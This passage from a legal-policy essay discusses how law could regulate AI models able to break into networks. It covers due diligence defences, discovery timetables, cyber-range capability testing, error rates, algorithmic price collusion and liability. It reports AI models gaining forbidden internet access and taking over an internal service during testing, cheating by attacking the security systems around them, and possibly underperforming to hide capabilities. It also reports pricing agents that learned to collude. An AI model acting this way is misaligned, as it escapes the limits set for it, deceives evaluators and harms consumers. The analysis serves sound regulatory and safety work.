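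The test is whether the possession makes sense, which is easier to investigate than a person's private plans. It can still give the wrong answer. A technician who plans to do harm may pass if the samples are ones he normally keeps in the lab freezer. An amateur who keeps plague at home will probably fail, even if his purpose is innocent. If prosecutors can prove the technician's plan, they can still charge him with the older offence, which carries up to life in prison.

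At a U.S. Senate hearing soon after the change, one senator complained that prosecutors still had to show why somebody should not have a deadly germ. That seems the right burden for an offence punishable by ten years in prison. The government can also ask a civil court to stop someone from keeping an agent with no apparent peaceful justification. In that case, the U.S. Code makes a peaceful purpose an affirmative defence, which generally means the holder has to prove it. An AI law could divide the burden of proof in the same way. A regulator could get an order to secure or delete a model unless the holder justified keeping it, but a prosecutor seeking a prison sentence would have to disprove the justification.

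A vague test also lets investigators pursue people who merely look odd. In 2004 the FBI used the biological weapons law to investigate Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo whose exhibitions included harmless bacteria. A grand jury indicted him only for mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. People with a university post will usually find it easier than others to persuade investigators that their work is "bona fide".

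This would be a particular problem in computer security, where hobbyists find many serious faults. A court should give less weight to a person's job title than to whether they had the network owner's permission, kept the model away from other networks and recorded what it did. A criminal who started a "research" blog as cover would fail this test because they would not have their victims' permission.

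### Proof of reasonable care

Someone who didn't know they had a forbidden model may have no justification for holding it. A due diligence defence protects them if they prove that they took all reasonable care. The leading Canadian decision on this defence is the Supreme Court's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978).

The city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired a company to dispose of its rubbish. The company covered some freshwater springs and piled rubbish on top until the heap came within 20 feet of a creek. After a court convicted the company of polluting the water, prosecutors charged the city too. Four lower courts in turn acquitted the city, convicted it, quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial. The judges disagreed about whether the prosecution had to prove that the city had a guilty mind.

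Courts had often assumed they had to either require full proof of a guilty mind or allow no excuse at all. Justice Dickson, writing for the Supreme Court, recognised a category in between.

| Type of offence | What the prosecution must prove | How the accused can avoid conviction |
|---|---|---|
| True crime | The act and a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness | By raising a reasonable doubt about either |
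| Strict liability | The act | By proving, on the balance of probabilities, that they took all reasonable care or made a reasonable mistake of fact |
| Absolute liability | The act | Reasonable care is no defence |

Offences that protect public welfare, including pollution offences, belong in the middle category unless the legislature clearly says otherwise. Dickson thought it fair to make the accused prove that they took care because usually only they know what they did to prevent the offence, especially if the accused is a large and complex company. The same is true of an AI developer, which has the test results, the logs and the staff who understand them.

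Dickson also doubted that absolute liability makes people more careful. A company already taking every reasonable precaution has little reason to add another if precautions are no defence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* and other works that support strict AI offences argue that strict liability would make people more careful, but Dickson's objection is weaker against the offences they propose if those offences allow a defence of due care.

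To use the defence, an employer must have set up a proper system to prevent the offence and taken reasonable steps to make it work. Hiring a contractor is not enough. Dickson contrasted a householder who pays for rubbish collection with a large corporation that hands its industrial waste to a small, inexperienced firm. The corporation can choose and supervise the contractor, so it may be responsible for what happens. By that reasoning, an AI developer that hires another company to build a test environment should still check whether the environment is connected to the internet.

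An earlier Canadian case, which Dickson discussed, is even closer to AI model hosting. A fish company had about 60,000 pounds of lobsters on its premises, some below the legal size. The company knew it had the lobsters but not that some were too small, and the Supreme Court held that its staff's failure to find out was no defence. Dickson thought that a company that had done everything possible to find out might have had a defence. A website with thousands of models uploaded by strangers is in a similar position, except that measuring a lobster takes seconds and testing a model may take days. Reasonable care for the website might mean comparing uploads with known forbidden models, reading uploaders' descriptions and investigating complaints promptly.

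In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada held that combining absolute liability with possible imprisonment violated the constitution's protection of liberty. The case concerned a British Columbia law that required at least seven days in jail for driving with a suspended licence, even for drivers who didn't know about the suspension. A Canadian AI law with possible prison sentences would therefore normally have to allow at least a defence of due care. In 1991 the court accepted that a legislature could make the accused prove that defence, even when prison was possible.

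Judges may find it hard to assess care fairly after something has gone wrong. *The Due Diligence Defence*, an article in the Alberta Law Review, questions how recent Canadian decisions use hindsight, since businesses must design systems for hazards they haven't yet discovered. Once a model has broken into a bank, the test that would have revealed the danger looks obvious. A court should ask what a competent developer could have known and done at the time. But it should still be able to find that the whole industry was careless, because otherwise companies could protect themselves by all doing equally little.

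### Capabilities found after training

Developers can't apply for a licence to keep a capability they don't know about, and they may learn of it only from a late test, a customer's complaint or an intrusion. If possession became unlawful as soon as the model gained the capability, or as soon as the developer found out, even an honest developer would have no chance to comply. The law should allow developers a short time to comply after the discovery, much as the Model Penal Code requires that a possessor had long enough to get rid of the thing.

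A workable timetable might look like this:

| When | What the developer must do | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|
| At set points in training, before internal use, and after major changes to the model or its tools | Test for the capability | A fine, unless the developer proves reasonable care |
| Within 24 hours of credible evidence that the model has it | Secure the model: stop outside access, restrict copying and disconnect it from other networks | Possession becomes unlawful |
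| Within 72 hours | Report the discovery to the regulator | Possession becomes unlawful |
| Within 30 days | Delete the model, remove the capability and test again, or apply for a licence | Possession becomes unlawful |
| While the regulator considers an application | Keep the model secured and use it only for agreed tests | Possession becomes unlawful |

The time limit has to start when there is credible evidence, because a developer could otherwise delay it by ordering another test. The forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026 might not have been clear enough to start it, but their discovery in July that agents had taken over an internal service almost certainly would have been. The rule would have let OpenAI keep its model, but not resume testing two days later without properly securing it.

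OpenAI has since accepted that duties should begin before release. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls.

A developer that sets out to train a hacking model knows what it is making, so it should get a licence first. If any other developer discovers that it has such a model and reports it promptly, prosecutors should not be able to use the report as evidence that it possessed the model unlawfully before then. The developer should lose that protection if it lied or had known for months. The regulator also needs a deadline for deciding licence applications, or a developer could keep a dangerous model for years by always having an application pending.

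Training a model to refuse requests should not count as removing the capability. The regulator would have to test whether the capability comes back after a reasonable amount of retraining.

#### When a user adds the capability

The timetable works less well for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A user who trains a lawful model to attack networks possesses the altered version and knows what it is for. The original developer can't control or delete that copy, so the developer's duty has to come before release. The developer should test what capabilities an ordinary user could add with modest effort, and withhold the weights if any of them are forbidden.

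A model can become part of a forbidden combination without anyone altering it. If a stranger publishes a free tool that lets an old coding assistant break into networks, thousands of people who downloaded the assistant years ago will be able to assemble such a combination, though their property, like the rifle in *Staples*, looks the same as before.

The biological weapons law excludes agents in their natural environment unless someone has cultivated, collected or extracted them, so a castor plant in the garden is legal but ricin extracted from its beans may not be. An AI law could similarly exclude an ability that nobody has brought out through retraining or special tools. This would protect ordinary users, but it would also leave many models on their computers whose dangerous abilities could still be brought out. If such a model became too dangerous, the regulator could issue a public recall,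 giving ordinary holders a fixed period after the notice to delete it. Competitors might try to provoke recalls of each other's products, so the regulator should publish its evidence and let developers challenge it.

### Illinois and the safe harbour

A safe harbour spares careful developers an argument about what a reasonable company would have done. A developer has to prove only that it took the listed steps, so the value of the safe harbour depends on which steps are listed. The list in Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, for example, is too easy to satisfy.

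The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations or over $100 million of computing from liability for "critical harms". These are at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, caused in certain ways, such as by a model doing something that would be a crime for a human, with no meaningful human intervention. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report on release.

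OpenAI supported the bill. Its spokesperson said in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) that the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Another OpenAI representative warned against inconsistent state rules. The bill would lapse if Congress passed overlapping requirements. Supporters can also reasonably argue that unlimited liability for catastrophes could keep developers from releasing useful models, and that published protocols give outsiders something to check.

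CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* quotes a statement from Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That exaggerates, because reckless developers would still be liable and the shield would not cover smaller harms. Oddly, though, a careless developer could be sued if its model seriously injured 99 people but might be protected if it injured 100. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass.

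The text supports the critics. The developer writes its own protocol, which need only summarise at a high level matters such as how it tests for danger and "whether and how" it uses outside assessors. It could apparently write that it uses none. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor a deployed model, but the shield requires the developer to follow the protocol only before release. The developer may even skip the documents if it doesn't reasonably foresee that a model will differ materially from one it has already evaluated. That exception suits AI badly, because developers run tests partly to find capabilities they didn't foresee.

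Suppose a developer promises to review security alerts within a day. After release, nobody reads them for a month, and the model breaks into a power company and causes a billion dollars of damage. The developer would fail the test in *Sault Ste. Marie*, because it had a system but took no reasonable steps to make it work. Under the Illinois bill, it could keep its protection unless someone had consciously disregarded the risk. A due diligence defence depends on whether the precautions were adequate and whether people kept applying them, and a safe harbour that ignores both can protect a developer whose precautions exist only on paper.

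The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the official record of the bill, lists no floor vote. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May. The governor instead signed SB 315 on 6 July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Starting in 2028, large developers must pay for annual independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Employees must have an anonymous way to report problems, and the company's directors must receive quarterly summaries.

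Those summaries would make it harder for directors to say that nobody told them about a problem. Audits could help too, but an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own plan may certify a bad plan. Under a good safe harbour, the regulator would set the minimum steps, the auditor would test whether they work, and a developer that failed to act on a warning would lose protection.

The rule against models that can break into networks should require a licence to keep one, and should give anyone who discovers one a short time to secure and report it. The small web-hosting firm could avoid a fine by proving that it regularly checked its servers for files left by former contractors and that a sensible check had missed this one. Once someone at the firm had good reason to think the file was a forbidden model, the firm would have a day to secure it, three days to report it and a month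 to delete it or apply for a licence.

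## Testing whether a system falls under the rule

Forensic laboratories nearly always agree on whether a white powder is cocaine. But two competent testers can disagree about whether an AI model can break into a network, because the result depends on the network, the model's tools and how long it may keep trying. If the prosecution doesn't have to prove intent, much of the trial will be about which test is more reliable.

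### How a hacking exercise becomes evidence

The tester begins by choosing tasks that resemble what the law forbids. For hacking, these are usually capture-the-flag exercises, which test one skill at a time, or cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used both in April 2026 to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran it on The Last Ones, a range in which an attacker needs 32 steps to explore a company's network and take it over. The range is better evidence for a rule about breaking into networks, because a model can be good at every step and still fail to complete a long attack.

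AISI describes its ranges as networks whose vulnerabilities experts have arranged into a chain, so a defence lawyer could object that the weaknesses were put there for the model to find. A newer range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, with three separately managed groups of Windows computers and automatic malware protection. The model starts on an attacker's computer with no passwords and has to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

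The tester also has to give the model hacking tools, a way to run commands and a budget, usually measured in tokens. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for Zero Energy, as a thief would try to do. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If a law counted only what a model could do for $200, it would cover a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra but not of GPT-6 Astra. A dollar limit would also cover more models as computing gets cheaper, which the drafter may want because the danger depends partly on what an attacker can afford.

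The pass mark has to settle how often the model must succeed. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts. AISI uses a stricter standard in another series of tests, where a model must succeed 80 per cent of the time, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains. Mythos Preview would fail The Last Ones by that standard. But if each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts will get in at least once with a probability of

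1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97 per cent.

A rule about capability should treat a system as capable if it succeeds occasionally, unless its failed attempts would have alerted the victim. Counting occasional success rather than average success makes a large difference in practice. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Irregular, reports an average success rate of 59 per cent across ten long attack scenarios, but the model solved nine of them at least once.

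An average also changes with the choice of tasks. AISI's April figure for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks was 73 per cent, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* puts it at 68.6 per cent in the comparison AISI published when it tested GPT-5.5. With a threshold of 70 per cent, the same model would have been illegal by the first figure and legal by the second. The regulator should fix the tasks and the threshold before anyone runs the test, and keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train for them.

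A human baseline helps a judge understand what a score means. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, so a witness could say that the model did more than two days' skilled work unaided. But AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. AISI's 80 per cent tests rank tasks by how long a human expert takes, and the longest takes only 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved the longest tasks nearly every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), so the tests could no longer measure the limit of the models' ability.

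Some developers use a different baseline. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a threshold based on whether the model enables a non-expert to find and exploit valuable security holes beyond what public tools allow. Amazon assessed this with automated tests and expert attackers. This is a sensible way to measure how much a model helps criminals, but it is the wrong test for a rule about models that need no human help.

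Finally, the tester should report how uncertain the result is. For three successes in ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7 to 65 per cent. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. The two versions had the same name, so a test report used in court has to identify the exact file. Even 12 successes out of 12 are consistent with a true rate as low as 74 per cent, but this hardly matters if the legal test is only whether the model can do the task.

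### Why a failed test proves little

A model may fail because the tester stopped it too soon. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and found that all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. Newer models generally made better use of large token budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may understate capability more with each generation. AISI's 80 per cent tests allow 2.5 million tokens per task. That limit would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy about 3 per cent of the way through.

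McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets instead of a single score. A prosecutor could then show a court what the model did with $50 of computing and with $5,000, and the judge could compare both results with the limit in the statute. Their hacking tests were generous in one respect, because the software reported whether the model had succeeded, and the model could use that feedback to determine when to keep trying. A real intruder often gets the same feedback, for example when a password is accepted or rejected.

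A poorly suited test setup can also hide a model's capabilities. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI did not tune its tests for the open-weight models it assessed in 2026 and warned that it might have slightly underestimated them. The tests also could not distinguish a model that lacked hacking skill from one that couldn't keep to a long plan. This matters for a possession rule because someone could add software to do the planning. A model may also deliberately underperform if it has an incentive to hide its capabilities.

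For these reasons, a failed test should never permanently protect the holder. AISI presented even its Zero Energy results as a minimum and thought the models' capabilities "likely exceed" them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

### What a successful test may fail to prove

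A successful test is more informative than a failed one, but it may not prove what the law forbids. A wrongly configured router in Zero Energy let the models pose as computers already inside the network. They had no passwords, but they could reach protected systems without first breaking through the outer ones. The test therefore shows that the models can take over a network from a foothold inside it. A statute that forbids models able to "break into" a network could require proof that they can get in from outside, and a good defence lawyer would argue that it does. AISI plans to test models starting from both inside and outside the network in the next version.

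The simulated network was easier to attack than some real ones. It had no security staff watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. An official at the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. But the agency noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The objection would help a defendant much more if the statute referred to "well-defended networks" than if it referred to "networks of the kind that businesses commonly use".

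The word "hardened", meaning specially protected against attack, has already led evaluators to different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. A model reaches it by developing working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or by planning and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's experts had seen Astra break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular, however, concluded that the abilities it observed were not enough to successfully attack fully hardened targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none at the highest level of difficulty.

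OpenAI's conclusion is persuasive partly because it was inconvenient for the company, which delayed parts of Astra's release. A court would still have to decide whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" systems. Irregular's difficulty levels are also an imperfect guide, because they are predictions. Astra solved 39 per cent of the "hard" challenges but only 30 per cent of the "medium" ones.

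A model may also succeed on a test because the answers were in its training data. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known security flaws, but OpenAI worried that it might have been trained on details of those flaws. OpenAI then built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator should likewise build a new test from more recent material whenever the existing one has been public for long.

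Courts should expect experts to disagree about how dangerous a system is, even when they accept its test scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview. Some noted that GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of tests, which may mean that Mythos was less exceptional than Anthropic suggested, but could equally mean that GPT-5.5 was dangerous too. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* also warns that testing in artificial environments gives only a limited understanding of real-world use.

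### The arithmetic of error

Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, of which five really have the forbidden capability. The test catches 90 per cent of those five and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 95. On average, it flags 4.5 forbidden models and 4.75 lawful ones. Only

4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 4.75) ≈ 49 per cent

of the flagged models are in breach. A prosecutor who told a jury that the test wrongly flags only one lawful model in 20 would be telling the truth, but the jury might wrongly conclude that the defendant's model was 95 per cent likely to be illegal.

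The share of flagged models that are forbidden depends heavily on how common the capability is. If police took the 100 models from a criminal forum and 50 of them could break into networks, the same test would flag 45 forbidden models and 2.5 lawful ones, so about 95 per cent of the flagged models would be forbidden. The proportion of models with the capability will also change as ordinary models improve. The National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

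Testing the flagged models a second time makes the result much more reliable. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it will also flag about 4.05 of the forbidden models and 0.24 of the lawful ones. About 94 per cent of the models that both tests flag are therefore forbidden. But the regulator misses 19 per cent of the forbidden models instead of 10 per cent, because a model escapes if either test misses it.

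It is hard to make two tests independent. If both stop the model after the same small number of tokens, they will tend to miss the same models. If two laboratories use the same faulty simulated network, they will tend to wrongly flag the same models. The second test should therefore come from a different team, with different tasks and tools.

The regulator still has to decide how much error to accept. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the capability, *F* the cost of wrongly forbidding a model and *M* the cost of wrongly allowing one. Forbidding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and allowing it has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Forbidding is cheaper when

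*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If wrongly allowing a model is nine times as bad as wrongly forbidding one, the regulator should forbid any model with more than a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. In the example, an untested model has a 5 per cent chance, so the regulator should allow it. A model that one test has flagged has a 49 per cent chance, so the regulator should forbid it. If a second test then clears the model, the chance falls to about 9 per cent, just under the threshold, and the regulator should allow it again.

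The rule's weakness is that nobody knows *M*. Someone who fears a catastrophe might set it at 999 times *F*, which puts the threshold at 0.1 per cent. But a model that passes the first test still has about a 0.6 per cent chance of having the capability, so the regulator would have to forbid it anyway. In this example, one test can change the decision only if *M* is between roughly one and 180 times *F*. People who set *M* higher than that should say openly that they are arguing for a ban on all 100 models or for a much better test.

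### How sure a court should be

How bad a mistake is depends on what happens to the holder, so the standard of proof should too. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, which treats mistakes in either direction as equally bad. Criminal courts generally refuse to turn "beyond reasonable doubt" into a percentage, but the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If wrongly finding against a holder is ten times as bad as wrongly clearing one, the threshold is about 91 per cent.

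| What the state wants to do | Suitable standard | One positive test (49 per cent) | Two independent positive tests (94 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a licence or have the model secured | A substantial risk, such as 10 per cent | Enough | Enough |
| Impose a fine | More likely than not | Just short | Enough |
| Send someone to prison | Beyond reasonable doubt | Far short | Not enough on its own |

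A low standard is reasonable for refusing a licence because the applicant loses the use of a tool, not their liberty, and can ask for another test. The same standard would be unreasonable if the regulator took a year to arrange that test, because a security firm that couldn't use its main tool for that long might go out of business.

Two positive tests pass Blackstone's line, but about one in 18 of the models they flag would still be lawful. Few people would accept that error rate for prison sentences. The regulator can also already have the model secured on weaker evidence, so mistakenly acquitting the holder would leave the public in little danger from that copy. This makes *M* smaller, so the standard of proof should be higher.

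The prosecution should instead have to demonstrate the capability. An independent expert could run the seized model against a realistic network, starting from outside, and show the court how it got in. The jury would then judge a particular break-in rather than rely on the test's average error rate. The defence could search the records of the break-in for a faulty router or a planted password, and should also be able to repeat the run. The prosecution would still have to prove what the holder knew, since the demonstration would prove only what the model can do.

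### Judging what a system has done

Capability tests don't measure how a model tends to behave. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very difficult hacking tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. But Astra is the better hacker, so a possession rule based on such tests might forbid Astra and allow GPT-5.6 Sol, which behaved worse.

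A law about use avoids this problem by judging what a system did. Access logs usually make that fairly easy for break-ins. Price-setting is much harder, since a high price might result from collusion or from high costs. It is also where researchers have developed the most precise test that does not depend on intent.

Under American competition law, sellers generally can't be punished for keeping prices high without evidence that they agreed to do so. Courts can't read sellers' minds, so they look for communication between the sellers. Sellers who keep prices high merely by watching each other are not breaking the law, which leaves a gap if software can learn to do the same without any communication.

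In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published simulations in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, though they had been told only to maximise their own profits. The programs used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, report that one group later concluded that the simulations did not show such programs systematically learning to collude, and that another showed that similar prices can instead arise when programs try too few alternatives.

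Language models have made the question more practical, because they don't need a long period of trial and error. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents based on these models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level on their own, partly to avoid starting a price war. Small, apparently harmless changes to the instructions strongly affected how high prices went. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this "autonomous algorithmic collusion", meaning that nobody designed the agents to collude, so a prosecutor who searched their instructions for a plan to fix prices might find nothing.

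San Francisco has banned the use of algorithms to set rents. The ban is easy to enforce, but it also forbids software that would have lowered rents.

### The regret audit

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that lets sellers use any pricing software but requires them to show that they are competing. The audit relies on regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same.

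Suppose it costs a hotel $40 to service a room for a night. At $100 it sells 50 rooms and makes a profit of $3,000. On nights when its software tries $90, it sells 70 rooms and makes $3,500. The hotel's regret is $500 for every night at $100. A hotel that was competing would notice this and cut its price. If it keeps charging $100 for months, it is giving up profit it could easily make, perhaps because it expects its rivals to keep their prices high too.

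In general, if a room costs *c* and the hotel sells *x*(*p*) rooms at a price of *p*, its regret for not charging *q* is the average of

(*q* − *c*) × *x*(*q*) − (*p* − *c*) × *x*(*p*).

The auditor does this calculation separately for each price the seller used. Comparing the seller's total profit with what it could have earned from one fixed price would be simpler, but a colluding seller could pass that test by making a few good decisions. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, converted here to dollars, a seller can recognise customers who won't pay more than $50. It charges them $30 and everyone else $66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it would pass the simpler test. But whenever it charged $66, it could have made about 8 per cent more by charging $60, so it fails the stricter one.

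The audit requires the seller's prices, its sales, how likely its software was to choose each price, and a plausible range for its costs. The regulator estimates what would have happened at other prices from the occasions when the software tried them, giving more weight to prices it rarely tried. If the software chose $90 on one night in 20, each room sold at that price counts as 20. The regulator then adds a margin for error, and the seller passes only if the total is still below a fixed limit. The regulator does not need to establish whether the seller made an agreement, what its managers wanted or how the software works.

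This makes uncertainty count against the seller. An honest hotel whose software hardly ever tries other prices can fail because the regulator can't tell what it would have earned at those prices. Hartline and colleagues show that a seller can fix this at little cost by occasionally choosing a price at random. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes the requirement. If the seller never tried a price, the regulator assumes the worst result consistent with the data, and a seller whose regret is low even on that assumption passes.

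Costs are a bigger problem, because the regulator uses whichever cost in its range makes the seller look best. If the hotel could plausibly claim that a room costs $70, its profit would be $1,500 at $100 and only $1,400 at $90, so its regret would disappear. Any claimed cost of $65 or more would have this effect. Hartline and colleagues found that simulated sellers with excessive prices could pass this way even when the software used their true costs. The regulator therefore has to investigate what a room really costs, which makes the audit slower and more open to dispute.

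The audit also flags incompetent software. If a hotel's software charges $60 when it could fill the rooms at $90, it has high regret, though the guests have no reason to complain. Hartline and colleagues regard such software as simply bad at setting prices. That might justify an order to improve it, but convicting the hotel of price-fixing would be absurd.

The hardest objection is that the audit holds competitors' prices fixed, so it effectively requires a firm to set prices without considering how rivals would respond. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, asked in 1988 how a court could order a firm to do that. A hotel manager who keeps the price at $100 because the hotel across the road would match any cut is acting lawfully in the United States, but software that did the same would fail the audit. A legislature can defend the difference by arguing that software can monitor every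 rival all day and respond within seconds, which makes high prices easier to sustain. It should make that choice explicitly, and limit the penalty to correcting the software and paying a civil fine.

For the rule against models that can break into networks, the regulator should fix the target, tools, budget and pass mark in advance. One successful break-in from outside the test network should count as a positive result, and that result would be enough to make the small web-hosting firm secure its forgotten file. A fine should require a second positive test by a different team, and a prison sentence should require a demonstration that the defence can examine and repeat.

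## Deciding who answers for a breach and what follows

Suppose a model has broken into a hospital's network, and two laboratories agree that it could do so without human help. At least five parties might be responsible. The developer trained the model. The deployer built it into a tool for repairing servers and connected the tool to the internet. A user typed the instruction that set it off. The copy that broke in may have belonged to someone who had downloaded or stolen the weights. An officer of one of these companies may have had the authority to prevent the break-in. The law can hold several of them responsible at once, but if all of them are responsible for everything, each has a reason to leave the precautions to the others.

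### Who could have prevented it most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. He was writing about compensation, but a drafter can use the same test to choose whom a prohibition should bind.

Suppose the deployer could have prevented the break-in by spending $500 to block the tool's access to outside networks, while the developer would have had to spend $5 million retraining the model. The deployer looks like the right one to hold responsible, but if 20,000 companies use the same model, blocking access would cost them $10 million in total, twice what the developer would have spent to protect them all.

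Responsibility should also depend on what each party knew. Blocking a connection is an easy precaution only for a deployer that has some reason to think the model might attack something. A developer that found the capability in testing and didn't tell its customers should not be able to blame them for leaving the connection open.

A user who orders an attack could have prevented it simply by not acting, and so could a thief who uses stolen weights to carry one out. The developer can't switch off the thief's copy, but it could have guarded the weights better. A separate duty to secure weights, with its own penalty, would be fairer than making the developer answer for every crime the thief commits with them.

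Courts will find the test hard to apply because they must estimate the cost of precautions that nobody took. Companies can also undo the result by contract. A commentary on Mondaq advises businesses that use other companies' AI to check their indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's losses. A big developer might make small customers promise to reimburse its fines, which would leave the cost with the people least able to change the model. A statute can prevent this by making such promises unenforceable.

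### Blaming the machine

A defendant might try to avoid responsibility by arguing that the system acted on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a flight and claim a bereavement discount later. The airline described the chatbot as a "separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

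Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (section 1714.46 of the Civil Code) has barred defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system autonomously caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which such a defence had succeeded, so the law was a precaution. According to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author was thinking partly of cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves.

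Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read California's AB 316 as excluding any evidence about what an AI system did. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to a later legislative analysis (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025). Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault.

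In the hospital's case, the developer could argue that a human intruder had already got in through the same unlocked door, that the deployer had ignored its instructions, or that nobody could have foreseen a repair tool attacking a hospital. The last argument resembles the forbidden defence of autonomy, but foreseeability depends on what the developer could have known, so the hospital can rebut it with an old test result or a customer's complaint. A defence of autonomy might let a developer escape liability even if it had seen the danger coming. The foreseeability argument should also weaken with time. After the test intrusions of 2026, a developer would struggle to persuade a court that nobody could have expected a model with hacking skills to leave its test environment.

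The hospital still has to prove every part of its claim under AB 316, which doesn't create strict liability or decide which company in the chain should pay. A regulatory or criminal statute could usefully include a similar clause. Without one, a company might cite the system's independence as evidence that it took all reasonable care, even though letting the system act so independently may have been careless.

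### Company officers

Shareholders usually bear the cost of a company's fine, so it may not trouble the person whose decision led to it. American food and drug law deals with this by making senior managers criminally liable for some violations they neither committed nor knew about.

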